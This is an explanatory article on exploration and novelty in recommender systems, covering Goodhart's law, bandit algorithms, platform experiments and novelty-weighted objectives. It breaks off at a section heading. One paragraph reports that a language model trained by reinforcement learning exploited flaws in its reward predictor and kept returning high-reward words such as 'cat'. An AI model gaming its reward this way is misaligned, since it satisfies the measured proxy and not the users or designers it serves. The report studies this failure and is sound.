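# Exploration for learning and novelty as an objective in recommender systems

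## How a recommender chooses what to show

A recommender system selects the few items a user sees next from a catalogue too large for anyone to look through. Video apps, music services, shops and social networks all use one. Most of the items it shows resemble those the user has responded to before, but operators also have different kinds of reasons to include unfamiliar ones.

### From catalogue to feed

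Large recommenders work in stages because a careful prediction for every item in the catalogue would take far too much computation. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical example, a short-video platform with billions of users. Several retrieval systems first select promising candidates from billions of videos. A ranking model then scores these hundreds of candidates, and a last stage arranges the best into a feed, taking variety and business goals into account. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes three similar stages and lists fairness and monetization among the concerns of the last one. *UniSGR* (2026) describes four, adding a preliminary ranking after retrieval, and criticises the staged design because each stage optimises its own subtask rather than the final recommendation.

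Language models have begun to replace parts of this pipeline. A generative recommender generates a code for the item the user is likely to choose next, and could in principle replace the separate stages. But Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that such models are most commonly used for retrieval and pass between a hundred and more than a thousand candidates to a separate ranker.

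The ranking score is a prediction of how the user will respond. In the model that Su and colleagues work with, it is the probability that the user completes the video, where completing means watching more than a set share of it. The social network X released the code of its feed on January 20, 2026, and there too, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, predicted probabilities of engagement decide the ranking. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* sets out the order of events. The system gathers recent posts from followed accounts and from the wider platform, drops duplicates, blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen, predicts responses to the rest, and combines the predictions into a single score. A simple score of this kind has the form

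score(u, i) = w₁ · P(click | u, i) + w₂ · P(like | u, i) + w₃ · P(completion | u, i) + …

where u is the user, i the item, and the weights w fix how much each response counts.

After showing the feed, the system logs what the user does with it and uses the log as training data. Su and colleagues note that most industrial models train continuously on such logs, with a new version going into service daily or several times a day. The system's policy, the rule for choosing items based on the information it has about a user, therefore keeps changing in response to data collected by its earlier versions.

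### Value, reward and objective

What users value, the measured reward and the objective are easy to confuse. What users value is what they would want from the feed on reflection. The measured reward is the recorded response, such as a click, a completed video or a like. The objective (or target) is the quantity that the designers make the system maximise, such as predicted completions or long-term engagement. It includes the measured reward, but it can also weigh several rewards against each other and contain terms that do not depend on any user response.

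There is decent evidence that the reward a recommender gets for showing a post can differ from the post's value to the user. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study that surveyed 715 X users about their basic values, then compared posts from the accounts they follow with posts in their algorithmic feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People often reply to what angers them, and the ranking counts a reply as interest. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users ranked a feed by values they chose, and the resulting order did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from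 posts that an ideal feed would put first.

This evidence shows that a system can predict responses very accurately and still miss what its users care about. Stated values aren't a definitive guide either, because a survey answer is also only a measurement. Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of X users, concedes that a feed re-ranked by stated values could end up echoing personal tastes.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

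A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they actually care about. In *When Proxy Metrics Break*, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives an example from the music service. The company cares about long-term retention, which takes months to measure, so its teams track how often listeners press the like button. A listener who likes a song of her own accord probably means to come back to it. But a team can also raise the number of likes by enlarging the button, without anyone enjoying the music more. Schultzberg has seen changes that raised a proxy by 20% and barely moved the long-term figure. This is Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

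Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the idea into a mathematical model, and their illustration happens to be a recommender. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and true utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and pushes it as high as the resources allow. In the illustration the attributes are ad revenue r, engagement quality q, content diversity d and community well-being w, with

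U = r + q + d + w, subject to r² + q² + d² + w² ≤ 100,

and the designers, who find diversity and well-being hard to measure, choose r + q as the proxy.

Suppose the feed begins at r = 1, q = 5, d = 7, w = 5, so that U = 18. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say only that diversity and well-being start high; these values are one possible start, with zero as the floor for every attribute.) Trading diversity for revenue brings all four attributes to 5, where U reaches its maximum of 20. Up to this point, optimizing the proxy has also raised U. However, r + q is only 10 and can still rise to about 14.1, with r and q at about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being at zero. The system continues until it reaches those values, and U falls to about 14.1, well below where it started.

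The first theorem in the paper shows that if the optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it a little further to get more of something the proxy includes. The second theorem shows that the loss can become arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough and if, roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.

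Philosophical discussion has centred on that condition. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that it is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may have a minimum that prevents the harm. In his example, happiness x and beauty y give utility x + y, subject to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximising x alone leads to a utility of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at (3, 3) but better than starting at (2, 2). The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can surely fail in those cases too. Neth proposes Actual Balance instead, which holds when some omitted feature is currently above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The feed above meets this condition because, with well-being at zero, the other three attributes can add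 up to at most 17.3, which is less than 18.

The same figure shows that if the designers added diversity to the proxy, the system would end at 17.3 instead of 14.1. This is an improvement but still a loss compared with the start, even on the generous assumption that the designers can measure diversity accurately.

Neth stresses that the results concern the long run, and they do not show how quickly things go wrong. A recommender's proxy is also seldom simply a subset of what matters. Completing a video, for example, has little value in itself but tends to go along with enjoying the video. Neth calls this a correlated proxy and shows that the first theorem covers it too, since the theorem requires only that the proxy rise with whatever it measures.

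### The closed feedback loop

Even if completions were exactly what users valued, the log would still contain responses only to items that the system showed. Su and colleagues describe a closed feedback loop in which users respond to what they get, the system trains on those responses and offers more of the same, and much of the catalogue stays undiscovered. When the model overrates a video, viewers see it and abandon it, and the next version of the model scores it lower, but a video that the model underrates does not appear in feeds, so no data arrive that could correct the mistake.

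Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, recall a classic case in which a "greedy" learner, one that always picks the option with the best record so far, gets stuck on the worse option. Suppose a system has one place to fill and two videos, one that 60% of viewers complete and one that 70% complete, and it has tried each on a single viewer. There is an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that the viewer of the weaker video finished it and the viewer of the better one did not. The better video then has an average of zero. The weaker one already has a success, so its average will always stay above zero, and the greedy system will never show the better video again.

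Banihashem and colleagues review earlier proofs that such failures still have a substantial probability even after many initial trials. They also show that users do not fix the problem by experimenting for their own benefit. In their model, each user makes a short run of choices and has some reason to experiment early on, but there is still a positive probability that users collectively give up on the better option. Greedy learning can do well, however, when the circumstances of the choices vary enough or when a great many options are nearly as good as the best. A large platform probably has both to some degree, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often real feeds go wrong.

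Training on logged data can also cause problems at the retrieval stage. The data Chen and colleagues study record only one next item per user, so a common form of reinforcement learning penalises every other candidate the model proposes, including plausible ones. On a benchmark of office products, this training improved the top ten results but reduced the share of cases in which the user's actual next item was among the first 500 candidates from 52.8% to 47.7%. Items dropped at this stage never reach the ranker.

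### Novelty, diversity and serendipity

People who want to loosen the loop speak of novelty, diversity and serendipity, sometimes as if these were one thing. Novelty is how unlikely a random user is to have met an item already. A common measure is self-information,

novelty(i) = −log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of users who have consumed item i. An item that everyone has seen scores zero, and each halving of the audience adds one bit. The formula contains nothing about quality, and nothing about the particular user either. Diversity belongs to a list and not to a single item: it is the degree to which the items in the list differ from one another, for instance the average distance between pairs. A recommendation is serendipitous if it lies outside the user's past interests and the user welcomes it.

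For someone who watches only chess videos, an obscure lecture on rook endings has high novelty, but it adds little diversity to her feed and cannot be serendipitous, because she always watches chess. A cooking video that half the platform has seen has low novelty, but it adds diversity to her feed, and it is also serendipitous if she enjoys it. A clip of random noise would score high on both novelty and diversity, even though she would close it immediately.

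A small example can carry these distinctions further. A feed has two places, and three videos compete for them.

| Video | Viewers who complete it | Users who have already seen it | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 60% | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| B, less known | 70% | 1 in 8 | 3 bits |
| C, random filler | 20% | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |

The measured reward is a completed video, and the objective is the expected number of completions per feed. For simplicity, this example assumes that completion rates are the same for all users and do not depend on a video's position or the video next to it. A and B together yield 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 completions, compared with 0.9 for B and C and 0.8 for A and C. A system with accurate predictions would show A and B. But if a few unlucky early viewings leave it predicting a 15% completion rate for B, it shows A and C, and B gets no further viewings that could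 correct the prediction.

Unfamiliar items can enter this feed through data collection or through the objective. During data collection, the system shows B for a while to measure how many viewers complete it, but still scores items only on completions. Methods known as bandit algorithms govern how long B is shown. Designers can also add novelty to the objective, so that C's ten bits raise its score whatever its viewers do.

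The claim is that exploring to learn doesn't change what a recommender is optimizing for, and that the reason to explore ends once the learning is done. But a lasting reward for novelty gives the recommender a new proxy to optimize, which it can satisfy by showing random filler or shock content.

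## Exploration that stops once the system has learned

A recommender has to decide how many showings to use for checking videos it may have underrated. This is a case of the multi-armed bandit problem, named after an old nickname for slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payout rates, and each pull gives information only about the chosen machine. Thompson introduced the problem in the context of clinical trials, where the choices were medical treatments, according to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). In a recommender, the machines are videos, a pull is a showing, and the payout is the measured reward.

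Researchers judge a bandit algorithm by its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option:

regret(T) = T · μ* − (μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(T))

Here μ* is the expected reward of the best option and μ(t) is the expected reward of the option chosen at step t. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume for now that videos A, B and C compete for one place in the feed instead of two. B is the best, and each showing of A yields 0.1 fewer expected completions than showing B would, while each showing of C yields 0.5 fewer.

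### Epsilon-greedy choice

The simplest way to keep checking is to choose at random now and then. At each step, an epsilon-greedy algorithm picks from all the videos at random with probability ε, and otherwise shows the one with the highest average response so far. It then records the response and updates that video's average. The method is old, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls its original reference unclear.

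With ε = 0.1, one showing in ten is random. A random showing loses 0.2 completions on average, since a third of them go to A, a third to C and a third to B itself. That makes 20,000 lost completions in a million showings, and the next million costs just as much, although by then the system has long known which video is best. *Online Learning* (2018) describes this problem (with a constant ε, regret grows in a straight line) and the remedy, which is to let ε shrink over time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule,

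ε(t) = K / (d² · t),

where K is the number of options and d is a number smaller than the gap between the best option and the next best. For three videos and a d just under 0.1, ε(t) is about 300/t. The system chooses at random for the first 300 showings, 3% of the time around the 10,000th and 0.03% of the time around the millionth. The first million then contain about 2,700 random showings, and these cost some 550 completions instead of 20,000.

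Performance worsens quickly when d is not close to the true gap, which the designers of a feed don't know in advance because it is part of what they want to find out. Random choice also shows C as often as A, even when C has already done badly with a hundred viewers.

### Upper confidence bounds

A better method directs the checks to the videos about which the system knows least. It gives each video i the score

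score(i) = average reward of i + √(2 · ln t / n),

where t is the number of steps so far and n is the number of times the system has shown i. It shows the video with the highest score, records the response and recalculates. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed this rule, building on earlier work by Lai and Robbins. The second term is an exploration bonus. As Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, explains, it is the length of a confidence interval, chosen so that the true rate lies within the interval with probability at least 1 − 1/t. The score is therefore an optimistic but still credible guess. A video can come first because it is good or because the system has little data on it, and in the second case each showing reduces the bonus that put it there.

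A simplified bonus, 1/√n, is enough to illustrate the mechanism in the two-place feed. A and B have each been shown 10,000 times, and C is new.

| Video | Showings (n) | Estimated completion rate | Bonus (1/√n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| C | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| C | 5 | 0.20 | 0.447 | 0.647 |
| C | 6 | 0.20 | 0.408 | 0.608 |

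(The table assumes that the ranking model predicted C's 20% rate correctly from the start, since four viewings cannot average exactly 20%.) After four showings, C scores 0.70 and takes the second place from A. After six, it scores 0.608 and drops out. Each of those six showings reduced the feed's completions by 0.4, so learning about C reduced them by 2.4 in total. A's bonus keeps shrinking, and after about 14,700 showings A's score slips just below C's. C then gets a seventh showing, its score falls to 0.578, and it never returns, because A's score cannot fall below 0.60.

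Stopping permanently is a weakness when the early data are misleading. Suppose the feed had one place, A held it and B was the newcomer. If B's first three viewers all left, which has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, B would score 0 + 0.577 and would never get a fourth viewer. The logarithm in the full rule prevents this. Because t counts all steps, the bonus of a neglected video grows until the video is shown again.

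Exploration never stops completely. Under the full rule, C's showings in the two-place feed grow roughly as 2 · ln t / 0.4², where 0.4 is the gap between C and A. That comes to about 170 showings in the first million feeds and 260 in the first billion, so C's share of the feeds falls from about one in 6,000 to one in four million and tends to zero. Lai and Robbins proved that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that performs well across such problems, so some continued exploration is hard to avoid. For the three videos competing for one place, the guarantee proved by Auer and colleagues caps the worst-case loss at about 3,300 completions in the first million showings, compared with the 20,000 lost to a constant ε of 0.1. The rule also needs no advance knowledge of the gap.

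### Thompson sampling

In Thompson's 1933 method, the system keeps a probability distribution over each video's completion rate and adds no explicit bonus. At each step it draws one random value from every distribution, shows the video with the highest draw and updates that video's distribution with the response. A Beta distribution is convenient when rewards are either zero or one. If the system treats every completion rate as equally likely at the start, a video with s completions and f abandoned viewings has the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + f).

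The system explores a new video because the distribution for its rate is wide. At first, the video has a 40% chance of drawing a value above 0.6, A's well-established rate. That chance falls to about 4% if one of the first five viewers completes the video, to 0.6% after two completions in ten showings, and to about one in 6,400 after four in twenty. The system therefore tries the video less often as the evidence against it grows, without a preset schedule. The method worked well in practice long before anyone understood why. The first proof that its regret grows only logarithmically dates from 2012, according to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*.

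### The value of information

All three methods accept a worse showing now to make better choices later. The value of information is the improvement it makes possible in later decisions, so it grows with the number of showings still to come. For example, a new video D might have a completion rate of either 80% or 20%, with equal probability. Its expected rate is 50%, so showing it once in place of A, whose rate is 60%, loses 0.1 completions on average. If the viewer completes D, the probability that its rate is 80% rises to 0.8 and its expected rate to 0.68, so the system should continue with D. If the viewer leaves, the expected rate falls to 0.32 and the system should go back to A. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the trial adds an average of 0.5 · (0.68 − 0.60) = 0.04 completions to every later showing. It gains more than it loses if at least three showings follow, and over a thousand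 showings it gains 40 completions for the 0.1 lost.

If nobody will see D again after the trial, the information is worth nothing. It is also worth nothing if A's completion rate is 90%, because even learning for certain that D's rate is 80% would not change the choice. The calculation does not depend on how unfamiliar D is to the audience.

An ideal Bayesian planner makes this comparison for every possible sequence of showings and responses. If b stands for its current beliefs about all videos and N for the number of showings left, the best total it can expect is

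V(b, N) = max over i of [ expected reward of i under b + expected value of V(b′, N − 1) ],

where b′ is what the planner will believe after seeing the response. The second term already includes the benefit of knowing more. The planner therefore needs no separate bonus: it explores exactly when exploring leads to more expected completions, and a bonus on top would count the information twice. It can also leave a mistake uncorrected. If D's trial viewer leaves and only two showings remain, going back to A is optimal, even though there is still a 20% chance that D is the better video.

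No platform can carry out this calculation for billions of videos, because the number of possible belief states multiplies with every showing. Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling are practical substitutes, and the exploration bonus is a rough stand-in for the future completions that better knowledge would bring. A bonus of 1/√n, for example, is the same whether a video will stay relevant for years or only for a day. Some forms of bonus have been proven to leave the best policy unchanged, but the case for the simple bonus here rests on the weaker fact that it shrinks as n grows.

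### Graduation on a short-video platform

The proofs assume that responses arrive promptly and that the statistical model is right. Su and colleagues doubted that the advantage over greedy methods would necessarily hold on a platform with noisy, delayed feedback, so they set out to measure it.

They stop exploring a video once it has received a set number of positive responses, called the graduation threshold. It then gets no more exploration traffic and has to compete in the ordinary ranking. Their main measure is the number of videos that receive more than X positive responses within a period Y after exploration. If it included responses from the exploration phase, a platform could raise it by giving videos more exploration traffic.

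An ordinary A/B test cannot detect a change in this number. It gives the new system to a randomly chosen treatment group, but the treatment and control groups draw on the same catalogue. When users in the treatment group give an unknown video its first hundred likes, the ranking model learns about it and can recommend it to the control group as well, so both groups benefit and the difference between them disappears. Only the treatment group sees more uncertain videos, though, and its engagement may dip straight away. Such tests therefore often find that exploration has no effect or a negative one.

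Su and colleagues therefore divided the catalogue too. They assigned each group a share of the videos, keeping all videos by the same creator together, and recommended to users only videos from their own group's share. Each group's share of the catalogue has to match its share of the users. If 5% of users explore 5% of the catalogue, each video gets as much exploration as it would after a full launch, whereas exploration by 5% of users across the whole catalogue would have almost no effect.

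The control group used the normal system. The treatment group's system reserved slots for fresh videos and for "tail" videos with few positive responses. It selected candidates by their similarity to what the user had watched and ranked them with the normal model, so this first experiment involved no confidence bounds or posterior draws. In the treatment group, 119.4% more videos gained over 100 positive responses within seven days of leaving exploration, and 58.5% more gained over 1,000. Over three months, the increase was 48.2% at the 10,000-response threshold, 51.0% at one million and 53.8% at ten million. The seven-day gap widened during the experiment because creators in the treatment group made more videos that succeeded.

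The results at the high thresholds are more persuasive, because momentum from a video's exploration phase might explain a hundred likes but would not easily explain ten million. Still, the results count successful videos, and users have limited time, so part of the increase could be attention that moved from other videos.

Su and colleagues ran a second test to find out whether users benefit from a larger catalogue. For four weeks, they hid a random share of the videos from each user in the treatment group. The hidden videos stayed the same for each user but differed between users, so no video disappeared from the platform altogether. The retrieval systems nominated more candidates to compensate, so the ranker had as many to choose from as before. The number of daily users with satisfying interactions, as predicted by a model of survey answers, fell in proportion to the share hidden, and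 the loss grew over the four weeks.

The argument is weakest where it infers the value of exploration from this result. Random removal also takes away established favourites, and losing those may hurt more than gaining newly discovered videos helps. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the linear relationship may hold only within a certain range and that growing the catalogue could stop helping at some size.

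A third experiment comes closer to measuring the value of information. Su and colleagues kept the logs of the two groups apart and trained one ranking model on each. They then served both models greedily, without exploration, so any difference between them came from the data. The model trained on exploration logs was less uncertain in its predictions and produced higher long-term user satisfaction, and its lead was still growing after three months.

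### Neural Linear Bandit

Reserved slots are a blunt tool, because they treat all fresh videos alike. The Neural Linear Bandit algorithm estimates how uncertain the system is about each pairing of user and video, and it does so inside an ordinary ranking network. The network condenses everything it knows about user u and video a into a list of 128 numbers, φ(u, a), in its last layer. The algorithm assumes that the predicted reward is a linear function of these numbers, with weights β, and collects the pairs from the training data in a matrix:

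Σ = εI + sum of φφᵀ over all logged pairs

variance(u, a) = σ² · φ(u, a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ(u, a)

Here ε is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible (unrelated to the ε of epsilon-greedy), I is the identity matrix, and σ² sets the noise level. The variance is small if the log contains many pairs that resemble this one. If φ were a single number, always equal to 1, then Σ would be practically n and the standard deviation would be σ/√n, which is the bonus from the running example up to a constant. Unlike that bonus, the variance starts lower for a video from a well-known genre than for one unlike anything in the log.

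The rest of the method is Thompson sampling. For each candidate, the system draws a value from a normal distribution with the network's prediction as its mean and the estimated variance. It converts the draw into a completion probability and ranks the candidates by the result. Su and colleagues reduced the computation by inverting the matrix only once per training run. They set σ² by comparison with five separately trained versions of the model, because the spread of their predictions is a more reliable measure of uncertainty, though slower to compute.

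In a six-week test with 0.3% of traffic in each group, positive responses to fresh videos rose by 1.16% to 2.55%, depending on how recent the videos were. Users responded positively to 1.25% more topics, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose. The algorithm was more uncertain about new and unpopular videos, as it should be, but a user's level of activity made practically no difference to its uncertainty.

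In a separate experiment that divided both users and catalogue, Neural Linear Bandit increased the number of videos with over 100 positive responses in seven days by 5.33%, and the number with over 1,000 by 5.66%. Reserved slots produced the far larger gains of 119.4% and 58.5%, so those gains are not evidence for the more sophisticated algorithm. A plausible reason is that slots guarantee a new video some traffic, while a random draw only improves its chances of ranking above other videos, and it still usually ranks below them.

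Su and colleagues guess that users were more satisfied in the six-week test because the algorithm helped them discover new interests, or because people who watch short videos simply like fresh ones. If the second reason is right, part of the gain did not come from learning, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Learning one user's tastes

The experiments so far test which videos deserve an audience, whereas *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) explores what each user might like. There are too many users and videos to test every pairing, so the system, which runs on Facebook Watch, explores creators rather than individual videos. It finds creators whose audiences overlap with those of creators the user already watches, removes those the user has already encountered or who have a poor record, and then runs Thompson sampling separately for each user. Each video the user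 engages with counts as a success for its creator, and each video the user ignores counts as a failure. Exploration of a creator stops when the creator is either "connected" (success) or "expired" (failure).

Mahajan and colleagues divided users into four groups to separate the loss from exploring from the benefit of the data it produced. Exploratory videos made up about 6% of what the exploring groups saw. Some groups received recommendations from a model trained with the exploration data, and others from a model trained without it. Both training sets were the same size.

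| Compared with no exploration of either kind | Change in engagement |
|---|---|
| Exploratory videos shown, model trained without the data | −0.53% |
| No exploratory videos shown, model trained with the data | +0.28% |
| Both together | no significant change |

The first row shows what the platform gave up to get the information, and the second measures fairly directly how valuable that information was. A platform that judged exploration by engagement over these four weeks would see little reason to adopt it. However, strong connections, meaning repeated engagement with the same creator, rose by 3.50%, and strong connections with creators new to the user rose by 0.85%. Mahajan and colleagues report that such connections correlate with later engagement, but this does not show that they cause it, and the experiment was too short to show a later increase in engagement.

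### From graduation thresholds to better targeting

Other platforms have since adopted graduation. *MESH* (2026) describes a retrieval system at Pinterest that moves new items into a different category once they pass certain engagement thresholds. *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's main exploration system, in which an item leaves exploration either if it has collected enough positive responses or if the upper confidence bound on its engagement rate has fallen too low.

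A graduation threshold that counts only successes uses many showings when most newcomers are poor. The second exit limits this loss by also removing videos that score poorly. Suppose that graduation takes 100 completions. B would graduate after about 143 showings and C after about 500. If the system also dropped any video whose score, with the simple bonus of 1/√n, fell below 0.5, C would be out after 12 showings.

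Pinterest's exploration bonus is almost the one in the running example:

bonus = α / √(1 + β · impressions)

where impressions are showings, α sets the strength of exploration and β the speed at which it fades. There is no logarithm, so the bonus of a given item really does die away. In search results, where relevance to the query matters more, Pinterest scales the bonus by a power of the item's relevance and requires a minimum level of relevance. An off-topic image therefore gets little or no credit for being unknown.

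Gudmundsson and colleagues also argue that platforms explore partly to make up for bad predictions. Pinterest's models relied heavily on an item's past engagement and therefore underrated items that had none. During training, the engineers randomly hid this history so that the models had to learn more from the content. A model that rates new items fairly needs less exploration, which fits the theory because there is less to learn when the initial estimate is good.

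Pinterest maintains a holdout group that receives only older content, while the comparison group also receives new content but loses an equal amount at random. This tests the value of new items more directly than random removal does. Pinterest decided against dividing the catalogue as Su and colleagues had done, because it has many overlapping catalogues that would take a lot of work to divide consistently. Also, the behaviour of users who see only a fraction of the content doesn't reliably show how they would behave if they saw all of it. The gain in successful sessions from new content was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. The number of items that graduated within 28 days rose by 41%. A comparison between years can't isolate the effect of the system, since the supply of content may also have changed.

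A system can sometimes get better results with less exploration traffic. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, observed that a new video can fail because it is shown to the wrong people first. Their system, also on a large short-video platform, keeps a Beta distribution for each video's satisfaction rate, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and withholds the video from any user whose predicted chance of satisfaction is below μ − 2σ. If the system starts with no information about a video, and the video satisfies six of its first ten viewers, the cut-off is about 0.31. At 60 out of 100 it is 0.50, so the filter becomes stricter as data accumulate. In the live experiment, exploration showings fell by 20%, yet the number of videos that became recommendable rose by 10%, and users were more satisfied with the exploratory videos they saw. The 20%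 cut is a gain in efficiency if exploration is meant for learning, though it would be a loss if the aim were to deliver novelty.

### Interests proposed by language models

Bandit algorithms can only choose among the options that retrieval supplies, and the closed feedback loop narrows those options too. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs for User Interest Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, used a language model to suggest topics outside the user's history. They grouped a platform's videos into 761 topics and asked the model, for every ordered pair of topics, what a person with those two interests might enjoy next. They stored the answers in a table of 579,121 entries that the live system could consult instantly. An ordinary recommender then picked videos within the suggested topic. In live tests, this method showed users more unfamiliar topics and received better feedback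 than the existing exploration systems, and it increased the number of active users.

In a follow-up, *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tried to improve the topic suggestions by reinforcement learning, with a second model's predictions of user feedback as the reward. After 5,000 training steps, the share of answers in the correct format had dropped from over 99% to 2%, and the model kept returning to words that earned high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys". A model meant only to suggest things to explore had learned to maximise predicted feedback by exploiting flaws in the predictions. The team then separated the two tasks. One model now generates several times as many suggestions as the system needs, and the other only selects the ones users are likely to welcome.

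The most recent live test drops the fixed list of topics. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*, had a small language model briefly describe each user's interests and suggest related new topics. For each request, the system drew one known interest and one new topic at random, found matching videos and passed them to the normal ranker. Over more than 30 days, watch time rose by 0.04% and the number of active users by 0.03%. Both effects are very small but statistically significant, and on a platform with billions of users they still involve many people.

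Videos from the new topics were shown 40.91% less often than videos from the known interests, but were 13.6% more likely to be watched when shown. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ranker scores unfamiliar content too low. They may well be right, but selection could produce the same pattern. If the ranker lets through only the most promising unfamiliar videos, those will do well on average even if rejecting the rest was correct. Showing a random sample of the rejected videos would settle the question.

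This design also has no described stopping point for exploration. A topic the user takes up will presumably enter the watch history and reappear as a known interest, but the design has no equivalent of "expired" for a topic the user keeps ignoring. Wang and colleagues chose random draws so that users would keep seeing varied topics between updates to their descriptions. The ranker still determines what appears, but the supply of unfamiliar candidates does not depend on how much the system has left to learn.

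### Slots that stay open

Even where every item graduates or expires, the platform continues to explore, because new videos keep arriving to fill the reserved slots. At Facebook Watch, the exploratory share stayed at roughly 6% by design. A user may therefore see about as much unfamiliar material in the fifth year as in the first.

A video qualifies for a permanent exploration slot because the system lacks data about it, not because it is novel to users. It loses its place once the system has measured it well, even if most users have still never heard of it. If uploads stopped and tastes stayed the same, a system that removes videos after either success or failure would run out of candidates and could return the slots to the ordinary ranking. If the system removed them only after success, videos that hardly anyone likes could occupy the slots for a long time.

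The size of the reserved share is a separate decision, which people made in advance in these experiments rather than leaving it to a bandit formula. With a fixed share, the system keeps exploring whether or not the additional information is worth it. A fixed share also guarantees an audience to whatever counts as new, which gives creators a reason to seek that traffic for its own sake.

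## Novelty as a lasting part of the objective

Designers who want unfamiliar items in the feed for their own sake can add a lasting reward for novelty to the objective. This reward can take several mathematical forms, which favour quite different unfamiliar items.

### A weighted sum

The simplest form adds novelty to the predicted reward:

score(i) = predicted reward of i + λ · novelty(i)

The weight λ sets how much each unit of novelty counts. With completed videos as the reward and λ = 0.05 per bit, the three videos in the running example score as follows.

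| Video | Completion rate | Novelty | 0.05 × novelty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, familiar | 0.60 | 1 bit | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B, less known | 0.70 | 3 bits | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| C, random filler | 0.20 | 10 bits | 0.50 | 0.70 |

C now beats A, so the feed consists of B and C. Its expected completions drop from 1.3 to 0.9, but it gains nine bits of novelty, which count as 0.45 completions under this objective. The system already knows C's completion rate exactly, so C will stay in the feed however much more data it collects. The exploration bonus, by contrast, put C in the feed for only a handful of showings.

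The novelty term can also shrink, but it does so as a video's audience grows. C's novelty falls to nine bits once its audience has doubled to 1 in 512 users, and A then ties with it. On a platform with a billion users, that doubling takes nearly a million more viewers and loses about 390,000 completions, whereas learning about C lost 2.4. By then, another video as poor as C but with a smaller audience can take its place.

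*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) traces this kind of sum to reinforcement learning, where researchers add an "intrinsic" reward to the environment's reward. The intrinsic reward may measure the system's uncertainty or some notion of curiosity. The formula looks the same in both cases, but whether the extra term fades depends on what it measures.

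### Choosing the exchange rate

λ is an exchange rate between engagement and novelty. At 0.05, twenty bits are worth one completed video. Somebody has to choose this number, and small differences can matter. C displaces A once λ exceeds 0.4/9, or about 0.044, so a designer who picks 0.04 keeps A and one who picks 0.05 loses it. If the feed had a single place, C would displace even B above about 0.071.

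Completion data can't settle the choice of λ, because they don't show how much a bit of novelty should be worth. A platform can test several values of λ and keep the one that brings the most users back. This is reasonable, but it still relies on the designers' judgement that return visits are what matters. Between tests, the system also keeps maximising the weighted sum, whether or not novelty still brings people back.

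According to *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), developers commonly control exploration and novelty through global settings, re-ranking or reward trade-offs, and look for the best balance between short-term accuracy and long-term gains. The paper criticises the underlying assumption that more exploration remains desirable until performance drops sharply, since users may stop benefiting before then.

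### Entropy regularization

Entropy regularization rewards a policy for spreading its choices. If π(i) is the probability that the policy shows item i, the objective becomes

expected reward + α · H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(i) · log π(i).

The entropy H is zero when the policy always shows the same item and highest when it shows all items equally often. A larger α therefore pushes the policy towards random choice. For a single place in the feed and known rewards, the best policy makes π(i) proportional to exp(reward of i / α), which gives these shares:

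| α | A | B | C | Completions per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.5% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 36% | 40% | 24% | 0.54 |

The shares don't change as long as α stays the same, even though the system has nothing left to learn about the three videos. The formula doesn't include familiarity, so C benefits only because the policy would otherwise rarely show it. The effect also depends on the size of the catalogue. At α = 0.1, one video like C gets 0.5% of the showings, but a thousand would together get 83%.

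Entropy can also help a system learn. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which it kept policies from settling too early on an inferior option, much as random choice does in an epsilon-greedy algorithm. Exploration would be temporary if α shrank to zero, but Chen and colleagues kept α fixed in their own tests.

### A multiplier for new topics

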